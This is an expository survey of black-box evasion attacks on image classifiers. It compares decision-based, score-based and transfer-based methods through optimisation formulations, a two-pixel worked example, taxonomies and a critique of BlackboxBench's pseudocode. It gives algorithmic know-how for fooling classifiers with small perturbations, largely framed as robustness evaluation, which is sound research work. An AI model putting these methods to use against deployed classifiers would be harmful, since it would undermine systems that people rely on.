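# Decision-based, score-based and transfer-based black-box attacks on classifiers: their shared algorithmic steps

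## Adversarial examples and attacks without access to the model

A black-box evasion attack changes an input slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, when the attacker cannot see the classifier's parameters. Nearly all the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a photograph to a class such as "stop sign" or "tiger cat". Researchers sort the attacks into three families by what the attacker gets back from the classifier: a label (decision-based), a set of confidence scores (score-based) or nothing (transfer-based). *SoK* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023) surveys 164 attacks on image classifiers from 2014 to 2023. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan et al., 2023) implements 59 attacks from a small set of interchangeable blocks, so the algorithms probably have more in common than their separate names suggest.

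### Scores, labels and small changes

An image classifier is a function that takes an image x, represented as a list of numbers, and returns one score for each class. The list has one number for each colour value of each pixel, often scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The scores may be probabilities, which add up to one, or logits, the raw outputs from which a network computes those probabilities. The predicted label is the class with the highest score.

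This last step discards information. An image that scores 0.51 for "cat" and 0.49 for "dog" gets the same label as one that scores 0.99 and 0.01, although the first is much closer to a mistake. The margin measures this closeness as the score of the true class minus the highest score among the other classes. It is positive when the label is correct and negative when the label is wrong. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label changes.

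*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example. Given an image x that the classifier labels correctly, a second image z is adversarial if the classifier gives it a different label, it lies within a distance ε of x, and it is a valid image, with every value in the permitted range. The difference z − x is the perturbation, and ε is the perturbation budget.

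Attacks usually measure the size of a perturbation by its ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of ε lets the attacker alter every pixel by at most ε. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 budget allows a big change to a few pixels or a tiny change to many.

Neither norm captures what a real attacker could do to a real photograph. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call this kind of limit highly restrictive, but defend it because it is precise enough to test and because a model that fails under such small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. They also describe two ways of measuring robustness, either by fixing ε and testing how badly the model performs within it, or by finding the smallest perturbation that produces an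 adversarial example.

Attacks can also be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier returns a particular class that the attacker chose in advance, such as "yield sign" for a picture of a stop sign. This chosen class is called the target class, which is different from the target model, the classifier under attack.

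### An example with two pixels

All of this fits into a drawing on a sheet of paper if images have only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. Suppose there are two classes and the margin of the true class is

m(x) = 2 − 2x₁ − x₂.

The clean image is (0.5, 0.5), where the margin is 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the classifier labels it correctly. The decision boundary is the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 2. The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.2, so each pixel may take any value from 0.3 to 0.7.

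How far away is the nearest mistake? In ℓ∞ it costs nothing extra to move the second pixel as far as the first, so the best plan is to raise both equally. Each 0.01 added to both pixels lowers the margin by 0.03, and the margin reaches zero after a change of 0.5/3, or about 0.167. In ℓ2 the shortest route runs at right angles to the boundary, with two units of change in x₁ for every unit in x₂. Its length is 0.5/√5, or about 0.224. (Points exactly on the line are ties, and the attacker has to go a hair beyond them.)

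| Image | Change in ℓ∞ | Change in ℓ2 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), clean | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0.7, 0.5), first pixel only | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| (0.667, 0.667), nearest boundary point in ℓ∞ | 0.167 | 0.236 | 0 |
| (0.7, 0.6), nearest boundary point in ℓ2 | 0.2 | 0.224 | 0 |
| (0.7, 0.7), both pixels at the limit | 0.2 | 0.283 | −0.1 |

Changing either pixel alone within the budget is not enough to cause a misclassification, but changing both is. The norm must also be specified to interpret the budget. If the budget of 0.2 were in ℓ2, the attacker would have no adversarial example, because the nearest misclassified input is 0.224 away in that norm.

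### What the gradient is worth

In the white-box case, the attacker has the model's parameters and can use back-propagation to compute the gradient of the margin (or of some loss) with respect to the input. This gradient shows how fast the output changes with each pixel, and back-propagation computes it for all pixels at once. In the example, the gradient of the margin is (−2, −1), so raising either pixel lowers the margin. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker needs only the signs of these two entries. Raising both pixels by the full 0.2 gives (0.7, 0.7), which the model misclassifies, so the attack succeeds in a single step.

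Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced this step as the fast gradient sign method. The perturbation is ε · sign(∇J), where J is the training loss and the sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1. For a linear model, this is the most damaging perturbation within the budget. It raised the error rate of a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. For a deep network, the step is only an approximation, but it is often good enough, and later attacks improve it by repeating it in small increments. In the paper's best-known example, the image network GoogLeNet labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a change of 0.007 per value, which is too small to see.

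Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such tiny changes matter because they add up. If a linear score over n input values has weights of average magnitude a, moving every value by ε in the direction that raises the score increases it by ε · a · n. The largest change to any one value is still ε, but the effect on the score grows with the number of pixels, which is large in real images.

Without the gradient, an attacker who picks the directions at random has an expected effect of zero on a linear score, because increases and decreases tend to cancel. Random guessing does poorly even with two pixels, since the misclassified part of the permitted square is a small triangle near the corner (0.7, 0.7), covering one sixty-fourth of the area. With n pixels there are 2ⁿ ways to choose the signs, and back-propagation finds a good choice in one pass.

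An attacker without the target model's parameters cannot run back-propagation on it, but may still be able to send queries, each of them one input for which the model returns an answer. If the answers include scores, the attacker could in principle estimate the gradient by moving each pixel value slightly up and down and comparing the results. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) calculated in *ZOO* that this takes 536,406 queries for one gradient of Inception-v3, a standard image network, because each of its 268,203 input values requires two queries. An attack may need hundreds of gradients, so much of the work on black-box attacks aims to reduce the number of queries.

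### Three ways to do without it

A transfer-based attack computes the perturbation on a surrogate model, a different classifier that the attacker has full access to, including its gradients. It succeeds if the perturbation also fools the target model. In a score-based attack, the attacker queries the target model and uses the returned scores to find changes that bring the input closer to being misclassified. In a decision-based attack, the attacker also queries the target model but receives only hard labels, the names of the predicted classes, so a change gives no information until the label flips.

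Hybrid attacks fall into more than one category because they use both a surrogate and queries. For instance, *GreedyPixel* (2025) uses a surrogate to rank the pixels, then tests changes to them on the target model.

The idea of evading a classifier is older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to work on spam filters a decade before 2014, the year in which it is commonly but wrongly believed to have begun. In that work, a few well-chosen changes to the words of an email got it past a linear classifier. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) moved from linear classifiers to support vector machines and neural networks, and used the gradient to disguise malicious PDF files. The paper also considers an attacker who does not know the trained model. This attacker carries out what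 is now called a transfer attack by collecting similar data, asking the target for labels where possible, training a surrogate on the labelled data and attacking the surrogate.

The first transfer results for deep networks also date from 2013 and used small images of handwritten digits. Adversarial images computed on one network also misled others, including networks trained on different data. In February 2016, Papernot, Jha and colleagues used this against a commercial service in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They trained a surrogate on synthetic inputs, which they labelled by querying a network hosted by the company MetaMind. That network then misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial images computed on the surrogate. Models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of such images. These attacks were untargeted and used simple data, both of which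 make an attack easier.

Later that year, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested transfer on larger networks and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Untargeted examples transferred well: GoogLeNet correctly classified only 5% of the images computed on VGG-16. The perturbations were rather large, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 on a scale of 0 to 255, and much smaller ones did not transfer well. Targeted examples almost never made another network predict the chosen label until Liu and colleagues computed them on several surrogates at once.

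Score-based attacks on deep networks appeared in December 2016 with *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016), which dropped the surrogate model. Its search perturbs a few pixels, measures the probability of the true class, and continues with the pixels that lower it most. On ImageNet, it changed about 0.5% of the pixels per image on average. The paper also describes a cruder attack that perturbs random pixels strongly and needs only the label, though it can push pixel values outside the valid range. In August 2017, Chen and colleagues used scores to estimate gradients. By updating a few pixels at a time instead of estimating full gradients, they nearly matched the success of a leading white-box attack.

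Label-only attacks had existed for linear classifiers since the spam work, but *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) presented the first effective one for deep networks on photographs and gave the family its name. Its Boundary Attack starts from any image that the target model already misclassifies, however different from the original, and moves it step by step towards the original while keeping the label wrong. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, the median squared perturbation per input value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for two white-box attacks. So an attacker who sees only labels can find perturbations about as small as those found with full access to the model, at least when many queries are allowed.

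### Why defenders attack their own models

Most people who run these attacks are not trying to break into a system. Biggio and Roli argue that designers should simulate attacks before deploying a system rather than wait for someone else to find its weaknesses. Carlini and colleagues add two reasons unrelated to crime. First, adversarial examples are inputs on which machines fail and people do not, so counting them is one way to measure progress. Second, an attack can reveal rare failures that random testing would miss. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while a search for failures may find it quickly.

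Defenders have the model's parameters, but they can still have reason to use black-box attacks, because the white-box attacks they run fail when the model's gradient vanishes or is misleading. This is called gradient masking, and the adversarial examples still exist when it happens. Carlini and colleagues point out that robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to a black-box one, but not the reverse. However, a defender can only run particular white-box attacks, and withstanding those does not establish robustness to every white-box attacker.

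Croce and Hein demonstrate gradient masking on one defended model for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The model's logits were so large that nearly every entry of the gradient was rounded to zero in computer arithmetic, and a standard gradient attack failed. Dividing all the logits by a constant made the attack work, and the model proved much less robust than it had seemed. This division doesn't change the predicted labels, so a decision-based attack would have run identically on both versions, and the masking would not have hindered it.

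For this reason Croce and Hein included a score-based method, Square Attack, alongside three white-box attacks in their test suite AutoAttack. They ran the suite on more than 50 defended models from published papers. All but two of the models were less accurate under attack than the original papers had reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points. These figures are for the whole suite and do not isolate Square Attack's contribution. AutoAttack has become a standard check, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it, including Square Attack, to measure the robustness of its own models.

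## What the attacker learns from the target: labels, scores or nothing

Every black-box attacker wants a misclassified image close to the original, but how the attacker measures progress depends on what the target model returns. Zheng and colleagues therefore write a separate optimisation problem for each family of attacks. In each problem, x is the clean image, y is its true label and x* is the adversarial image the attacker wants to find.

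### Three optimisation problems

A decision-based attack solves

minimise D(x, x*) subject to f(x*) ≠ y,

where f(x*) is the label that the target model returns and D is a distance, such as the ℓ2 norm of x* − x. For a targeted attack, the constraint becomes f(x*) = t, where t is the chosen class. Checking the constraint takes one query, and computing the distance takes none. Since labels give no warning before they flip, the usual plan is that of the Boundary Attack: hold on to an image that is already wrong and bring it closer to x.

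A score-based attack solves

minimise max(0, Δ(x*)) subject to ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε,

where Δ(x*) is the margin. For a targeted attack, Δ is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of t. Here the distance has a fixed limit and the margin is the quantity to reduce. The max means that the attacker gains nothing by pushing the margin below zero, so the attack can stop once the label is wrong.

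A transfer-based attack solves

maximise L(f′(x + z), y) over all perturbations z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε,

where f′ is the surrogate model and L is a loss that is high when the surrogate gives the true label a low probability. The target model f appears nowhere in this problem, and the attacker has no contact with it until the perturbation is finished.

In the two-pixel example, the clean image is (0.5, 0.5) and the margin is 2 − 2x₁ − x₂. A decision-based attack that minimises the ℓ2 distance searches for a point just beyond (0.7, 0.6). A score-based attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 may stop anywhere in the small triangle of misclassified points near (0.7, 0.7). A transfer-based attack with a linear surrogate goes to the corner of the permitted square where the surrogate's margin is lowest. If the surrogate's margin also falls as either pixel rises, that corner is (0.7, 0.7) and the attack works, even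 if the sizes of the two pixels' effects are badly wrong in the surrogate. If the surrogate has the wrong sign for the second pixel, the corner is (0.7, 0.3), where the target's margin is still 0.3, and the attack fails.

The feedback an attack uses is a better guide to its family than its objective, because the pairing of objective and feedback is partly a convention. *GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a score-based attack that minimises distance. The attack finds a point on the decision boundary, then uses the scores to guide its search along the boundary for points closer to the original image. A decision-based attacker can likewise fix ε in advance and stop at the first misclassified image within it.

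### Scores determine the label, but not the reverse

An attacker who sees scores can work out the label (ties aside), and so can run any decision-based attack by ignoring everything except the top class. The best possible attack with scores is therefore at least as good as the best possible attack with labels. Many different sets of scores produce the same label, so an attacker who sees only labels cannot run a score-based attack in the same way. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes score-based attacks as generally stronger and harder to defend against.

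Real services often return more than a single label but less than a full set of scores. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes two such cases. The Google Cloud Vision interface returned scores for only some of the top classes, and the scores did not add up to one. Photo-tagging apps may attach several labels in order of confidence but give no scores. These kinds of feedback can't all be ranked from least to most informative. An attacker who sees five ranked labels knows which class is second but not how far it trails, while one who sees only the top label and its score knows that score but not which class is second.

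Ilyas and colleagues also measured how much their attacks slowed down as they hid more of the classifier's output. They ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, using 1,000 images, or 100 for the label-only attack.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

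Losing the last score multiplied the median number of queries by about 54, but the algorithm also changes from row to row. Without scores, Ilyas and colleagues estimated a substitute by adding random noise to an image many times and measuring how often the target class still ranked first. Each substitute score therefore takes a batch of queries, and each gradient estimate takes many such scores. The median of 2.7 million queries reflects that method, and later label-only attacks need far fewer.

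Transfer-based attacks are hard to place in this ordering. They rank last because they use none of the target's answers, but they need a surrogate model, which a query-based attacker may not have. An attacker with a good surrogate and no queries could do better or worse than one with a thousand queries and no surrogate.

### Why a label has no useful gradient

*Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) explains what goes wrong when an attacker gives a score-based attack labels instead of scores. A label amounts to a score of 1 for the predicted class and 0 for every other class. The margin is then 1 wherever the target model is right and −1 wherever it is wrong. This makes the margin a step function of the image, flat on both sides of the decision boundary with a sudden drop at the boundary.

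Suppose the attacker in the two-pixel example tests each pixel by raising it by 0.01. An attacker who sees scores can observe the margin fall from 0.5 to 0.48 for the first pixel and to 0.49 for the second. Dividing these changes by 0.01 gives the exact gradient, (−2, −1). This takes three queries, including one on the clean image. If the classifier returns only labels, all three queries return the correct label, so the estimated gradient is (0, 0). The attacker learns only that the boundary is not within 0.01 of the clean image in either direction tested.

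Larger steps do not solve the problem, since raising the first pixel by the full 0.2 still leaves the label correct. The label changes only at the boundary, so label-only attacks have to search there. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) gives this as the main reason the setting is hard.

### Turning labels into a distance

Cheng and colleagues get round the step by searching over directions instead of images. For a direction θ, they define

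g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ y.

The function g(θ) is the distance from the clean image x to the nearest misclassified image along the direction θ. The targeted version instead requires f(x + λθ/‖θ‖) = t, where t is the target class. The attack looks for the direction with the smallest g. Although the label can only change in jumps, a small change in the direction θ usually changes g only slightly, so an optimiser can minimise g.

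The attacker can measure g from labels alone by using binary search. Suppose the attacker in the two-pixel example knows that the target model misclassifies (0.9, 0.8), which is a distance of 0.5 from the clean image. A fraction s of the way from the clean image to this point, the image is (0.5 + 0.4s, 0.5 + 0.3s) and the margin is 0.5 − 1.1s. The boundary is therefore at s = 0.5/1.1, or 45.5% of the way. The attacker can't see the margin, so it has to find the boundary by repeatedly querying the midpoint of the remaining interval.

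| Query | Fraction of the way | Label | The boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | wrong | 0 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | correct | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | correct | 0.375 and 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4375 | correct | 0.4375 and 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.46875 | wrong | 0.4375 and 0.46875 |
| 10 | 0.4541 | correct | 0.4541 and 0.4551 |

Each query halves the interval, so ten queries shrink it to 1/1024 of the segment, which is about 0.0005 in distance. The attacker keeps the misclassified end. An attacker with scores would have needed only the margins at the two ends, 0.5 and −0.6, and could have drawn a straight line between them. (This works exactly only because the example is linear.)

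The direction (4, 3) gives g = 0.227, (1, 0) gives 0.25 and (1, 1) gives 0.236. The minimum is 0.224, for (2, 1). An attacker who can compare these values can turn step by step towards the best direction without seeing a score.

Checking whether the boundary is nearer than a given distance can take fewer queries than measuring how far away it is. *Sign-OPT* (2019) points out that one query at distance λ along a direction shows whether the boundary there is nearer or farther than λ. If the attacker's best distance so far is 0.227, a single query at that distance along (2, 1) returns a wrong label, so the boundary is nearer in that direction and the new direction is better. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump, another label-only attack, use single label queries to estimate gradients.

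Binary search always finds a point where the label changes, but it may not be the nearest one. If the boundary is not straight, the search line may leave the true class, re-enter it and leave it again. Cheng and colleagues therefore begin with a slower search, querying points at distances α, 2α, 3α and so on until the label changes, and then use binary search within the last interval. This can still miss a misclassified region thinner than α. Later in the attack, when θ has turned only slightly, they start from the previous value of g and move out or in by 1% at a time until the boundary lies between two points.

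The attack takes many queries, because it needs many values of g and each value takes several queries. On ResNet-50, Cheng and colleagues reached an average ℓ2 perturbation of 4.71 after about 127,000 queries per image. The Boundary Attack, which takes random steps along the boundary, reached 5.98 after about 123,000, and a white-box attack reached 1.94. Cheng and colleagues' attack also worked on gradient-boosted decision trees, which have no gradient to compute even with access to their parameters.

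Recent attacks keep g but search for its minimum differently. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) uses the same definition of g, and *GuidedRay* (2026) describes a search that flips the signs of blocks of pixels in θ and keeps each flip that brings the boundary closer.

### Four axes instead of three names

The family names describe only the answers an attacker gets. Suya and colleagues also sort attacks by what the attacker starts with, which gives them four axes.

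| Axis | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Query access | no queries before the final input; or interactive queries, each of which can depend on earlier answers |
| Feedback | hard label; scores of the top k classes; scores of all classes |
| Quality of auxiliary data | no, partial or complete overlap with the data distribution of the target model |
| Quantity of auxiliary data | too little to train a useful model; or enough |

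Auxiliary data means the images the attacker has at the start. These can overlap with the target's training data in the images themselves or in the set of classes. An attacker targeting a face-recognition system, for example, may have a few photographs taken under the right conditions but little hope of getting thousands. Ready-made models complicate the classification because an attacker can download one instead of collecting data. Suya and colleagues classify such an attacker as having no data, but rate data quality by the data used to train the downloaded model.

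Feedback matters only if the attacker can make queries, so there are four kinds of access (none, labels, top-k scores and all scores). Combined with six kinds of data, these give 24 combinations. Suya and colleagues found no published attack for half of them, including every combination in which the attacker has plenty of data that overlaps only partly, or not at all, with the target's. They consider this perhaps the most realistic situation, because the internet is full of roughly similar images while a company's training set is private.

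The taxonomy has no axis for the query budget, so an attacker with ten queries and one with a million can fall in the same cell, although hardly any method would suit both. *GuidedRay* also notes that some recent label-only attacks use extra resources, so "label-only" does not fully describe what an attacker needs.

### Attacks that are hard to classify

Researchers disagree on whether transfer-based attacks are black-box attacks. The US standards institute NIST (2025) divides black-box evasion attacks into score-based and decision-based attacks and treats transfer separately. Zheng and colleagues count transfer-based attacks as black-box, as do Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, but some attacks are hard to place under either scheme.

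One is the attack by Papernot and colleagues, who trained their surrogate on the target's own answers. After a first round of training on a small set of images, they made a new image from each old one by moving it in a direction in which the surrogate's output changed quickly, asked the target model for labels, trained again and repeated the process. Zheng and colleagues define transfer-based attacks as working offline, without interacting with the target model, which would exclude this one. NIST counts it as transfer, while Suya and colleagues list it under interactive access with hard labels. (NIST also describes the queries as score-based, but Papernot and colleagues assume access to labels only.)

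Both classifications are defensible because the attacker queries the target only while building the surrogate, and can then attack any number of images without further feedback. An ordinary decision-based attack needs new queries for every image. With a surrogate, the average number of queries per image therefore falls towards zero as the number of images grows, but the total number of queries stays the same.

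A transfer-based attack that produces several candidates can also learn from the target's labels: if the attacker sends the candidates one at a time and watches for a wrong label, each attempt is a query that returns a hard label. *SEP-Attack* (2026), which concerns text classifiers, describes trying every candidate on the target as the naive solution. It instead ranks the candidates using local models and sends only the best few. This saves queries, but an attacker who sends five candidates still has five chances to succeed, even if the attacker can't see the results and so learns nothing from the target.

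*How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon, 2023) uses queries to choose the surrogate. Its experiments use 48 ImageNet models and give the attacker about 45 candidate surrogates for each target. The attacker sends 200 ordinary photographs to the target, compares its labels with those of the candidates and favours the candidates that behave similarly. The paper's method, FiT, combines this similarity with a test that needs no queries to the target and measures how well each surrogate's perturbation fools the attacker's other models.

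A score of 1 means perturbations as small as those of a white-box attack, and 0 means perturbations as large as those of label-only attacks with 2,000 queries. For DI, a transfer-based attack that transforms the image before computing gradients, a random surrogate scored −0.16, which is worse than using those label-only attacks without a surrogate. Choosing the surrogate by similarity alone raised the score to 0.18, by the local test alone to 0.38, and by both to 0.40. The best possible choice would have scored 0.52. Most of the improvement came from the local test, and the 200 queries used to measure similarity added only 0.02.

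Even the evaluation scores for methods that make their choices without queries assume some contact with the target. Maho and colleagues take only the perturbation's direction from the surrogate, then set its length to the smallest value that fools the target model. They note that in practice the attacker would find this length with a few queries along that direction. The length is the same quantity as Cheng and colleagues' g(θ), except for its units, with the direction θ taken from a surrogate.

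### When the attack with less information won

Interfaces that return only the top k scores are common, but Suya and colleagues found just one attack designed for them, by Ilyas and colleagues. (The "top-K" in the title of Reza and colleagues' paper is something else. It refers to the number of predicted classes that the attacker wants to replace, and their attack needs all the scores.)

Untargeted attacks need little adaptation when the classifier returns only its top k scores. The true class ranks first until the attack succeeds, so the attacker can always see its score and try to lower it. Targeted attacks are harder because the target class usually ranks too low for its score to be shown. Ilyas and colleagues therefore start from an image of the target class and blend in the original image while keeping the target class in the top k. With k = 1, the attacker sees the target class's score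 only when the image is already classified as that class, so the search resembles a decision-based one.

Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack, a strong random-search attack that uses full scores, to the same plan. Ilyas and colleagues had used a fixed threshold on the loss to decide when to shrink the perturbation. This did not work with Square Attack, so Suya and colleagues used a threshold that halves after ten unsuccessful iterations in a row. They compared the two attacks on targeted tasks with a limit of 100,000 queries, giving each attack only the top label and its score. They also ran SignFlip, a random-search attack that uses only labels.

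The adapted Square Attack clearly beat the older method as the number of queries grew, but SignFlip mostly beat both. SignFlip's lead may not hold at every query budget. Suya and colleagues report a success rate of 20% for the best label-only attack at 10,000 queries and more than 30% for their adaptation, but they don't say how many queries their adaptation used.

An attacker who sees the extra score can ignore it and run SignFlip, so the score cannot have made the task harder. The comparison therefore shows a weakness in the methods that use the score, not that the score is worthless. It also goes against a simple reading of Ilyas and colleagues' table, in which seeing the top score seems to reduce the number of queries by a factor of about 54. Much of that reduction probably comes from the difference in algorithms, because their label-only method was poor by later standards.

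Full scores give a much clearer advantage. With 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeds 20% of the time, while Suya and colleagues report almost perfect success for attacks that see every score. It is unknown how much of this gap an attacker could close with only the top few scores. Suya and colleagues suggest adding the available score to a label-only attack, although their preliminary experiments indicate that this is not straightforward. Reza and colleagues did something similar with full scores. They took the search path of CGBA, a label-only attack that looks for closer boundary points along a semicircle, and used the scores to estimate the gradient that guides it.

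## One pipeline for three families, and where it does not fit

Reza and colleagues could combine a label-only attack's search path with a gradient estimated from scores because the path and the estimate are separate parts of an attack. Zheng and colleagues divide every attack in BlackboxBench into such parts and arrange them in one pipeline per family. The decision-based and score-based pipelines have the same four steps. The transfer-based pipeline looks quite different, but much of the difference arises because the answers come from the surrogate instead of the target model.

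### The BlackboxBench pipelines

Zheng and colleagues call the steps of an attack blocks. These are the four blocks for attacks that query the target model:

| Block | Decision-based attack | Score-based attack |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | choose a misclassified image | choose a correctly classified image |
| Query | get the current image's label | get the current image's scores |
| Perturbation generation | compute a change that brings the image closer to the original | compute a change meant to cross the decision boundary within the budget |
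| Acceptance check | decide whether to apply the change | decide whether to apply the change |

The attack repeats the last three blocks until it reaches its goal. The two families share this outline, but Zheng and colleagues wrote two independent modules because they found that the contents of each block differ so much between the families.

The transfer-based pipeline is built on I-FGSM, the iterative version of the fast gradient sign method. Each iteration has four steps:

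1. Transform the current image, for example by resizing it at random.
2. Compute the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the transformed image.
3. Turn the gradient into an update direction g, for example by averaging it with earlier gradients.
4. Move the image a small distance α in that direction.

Plain I-FGSM skips the transformation and uses the gradient as it is. Under an ℓ∞ budget the move is

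x* ← Clip(x* + α · sign(g)),

where Clip brings back any value that has moved more than ε from the clean image. There is no acceptance check, so the attack keeps every step.

In the two-pixel example, suppose the surrogate has the correct sign for both pixels, ε is 0.2 and α is 0.05. Each step raises both pixels by 0.05 and lowers the target's margin by 0.15. The margin goes from 0.5 to 0.35, 0.2, 0.05 and −0.1, so the fourth step produces an adversarial example. The attacker doesn't know that it has succeeded. If the attack runs for 100 iterations, the remaining 96 leave the image at the corner (0.7, 0.7), because Clip undoes any further movement.

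The parts are easiest to swap in the transfer-based pipeline. According to the README of the BlackboxBench repository, each block has its own file of functions, and a short configuration file selects the functions by name. Replacing the plain gradient with an accumulated one turns I-FGSM into MI-FGSM, and adding random resizing gives DI-FGSM. The README lists 15 query-based attacks, each in a single file, and describes no similar way to swap their parts. It supports easy recombination mainly for transfer-based attacks, although Zheng and colleagues present this as an advantage of the whole codebase.

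### Two versions of the pseudocode

In the main text, the acceptance check filters proposed changes, and only those that pass are added to the current image. The pseudocode for decision-based attacks has two versions, and only the earlier one matches this description.

| | Earlier version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| The loop runs while | queries remain and ‖g‖ > ε | queries remain and ‖g‖ < ε |
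| After generating a change | check it | apply it, then check the new image |
| If the check passes | apply the change and continue | leave the loop |

The revised pseudocode ends the attack when a check passes, and it gives misclassification as its example of a passed check. This can't be right for a decision-based attack such as Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack, which starts from a misclassified image. The attack would end after the first step that kept the label wrong, with the image still far from the original.

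The revised version also reverses the loop condition. Both versions compare g with the perturbation budget, which makes sense if g is the whole difference from the clean image. The earlier loop continues while the image is too far from the clean one, as a decision-based attack should. The revised loop continues only while the image is close enough, so an attack that started far away would never enter it.

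The two-pixel example shows what the attacker loses by stopping too early. Suppose they have an ℓ2 budget of 0.23 and start from the misclassified image (0.9, 0.8).

| Image | ℓ2 distance from the clean image | Label | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.8), start | 0.5 | wrong | |
| (0.7, 0.65) | 0.25 | wrong | keep |
| (0.6, 0.65) | 0.18 | correct | reject |
| (0.7, 0.61) | 0.228 | wrong | keep |

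An attack that filters its proposals reaches (0.7, 0.61), which is within the budget, but an attack that stops at the first misclassified proposal returns (0.7, 0.65), which exceeds the budget and counts as a failure.

The pseudocode for score-based attacks has smaller problems. The revised version applies every change and stops once the label is wrong or the confidence in the true class is "sufficiently reduced". This works if every step is worth keeping, but it omits the test in attacks such as Square Attack, which keep a change only if it helps. Lower confidence also doesn't guarantee misclassification, since a class whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.5 can still rank first. The earlier version checks each change, but its loop condition tests whether the starting image, which never changes, is adversarial. This is presumably a misprint for the current image.

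These are probably mistakes in the write-up, not in the experiments. Decision-based attacks that stopped after one step would have done very badly in the benchmark, and Zheng and colleagues report steady progress among them. The confusion probably arises because the check for a wrong label has a different role in each family. A wrong label means that the search can end in a score-based attack, but only that the latest change is safe to keep in a decision-based attack.

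### One loop with a separate stopping rule

A loop that separates the acceptance check from the stopping rule can describe all three families. The version below is a reconstruction from the published attacks and does not appear in this form in Zheng et al.

1. **Start.** Choose a first image and get an answer about it.
2. **Propose.** Make a candidate from the current image and whatever is in memory.
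3. **Ask.** Get an answer about the candidate from the target model or a surrogate.
4. **Accept or reject.** Keep the candidate as the current image, or discard it.
5. **Update memory.** Store anything from the answer that could improve later proposals.
6. **Stop**, or go back to step 2.

BlackboxBench puts the query before perturbation generation, while this loop puts it afterwards. The BlackboxBench order suits attacks that measure a gradient and then move, while the order used here suits attacks that try a random change and then check whether it helped. Over many iterations the difference is small, because the attacker already has the result for one image when proposing the next.

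Memory is a separate step because even a rejected candidate can be informative. In BlackboxBench, the Boundary Attack starts with two step sizes of 0.01 and adapts them by a factor of 1.5 during the search. Other attacks store more than step sizes. The Evolutionary Attack, also decision-based, refines a covariance matrix that describes which directions are worth sampling. ARS-OPT, a label-only attack by Xu, Cheng and colleagues, uses momentum, so earlier steps influence the next one.

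A transfer-based attack runs the same loop but queries a surrogate instead of the target model. Each query returns a gradient, which carries much more information than a label or a set of scores but describes the surrogate rather than the target. The attack accepts every candidate and stops after a fixed number of steps. BlackboxBench's input transformation belongs to the query step because it changes the image that the surrogate receives.

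Four well-known attacks fit the loop. NES is the score-based method of Ilyas and colleagues, named after the natural evolution strategy it uses to estimate gradients.

| Step | Boundary Attack | NES | Square Attack | I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | misclassified image | clean image | image within the budget | clean image |
| Propose | random step, then a step towards the original | step along the estimated gradient | change to a random square patch | step along the signs of the gradient |
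| Ask | target's label | target's scores at nearby images | target's scores | surrogate's gradient |
| Accept | if the label is still wrong | always | if the margin falls | always |
| Update memory | step sizes | gradient estimate | lowest margin so far | latest gradient |
| Stop | small enough distance or no queries left | wrong label or no queries left | wrong label or no queries left | fixed number of steps |

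The entries in the acceptance row do not follow the division into families. NES and Square Attack both use scores, but NES keeps every step, as I-FGSM does, while Square Attack tests every candidate, as the Boundary Attack does. Square Attack and the Boundary Attack probably need this test because their random changes often make things worse, whereas a step along a reasonable gradient, as in NES and I-FGSM, usually helps.

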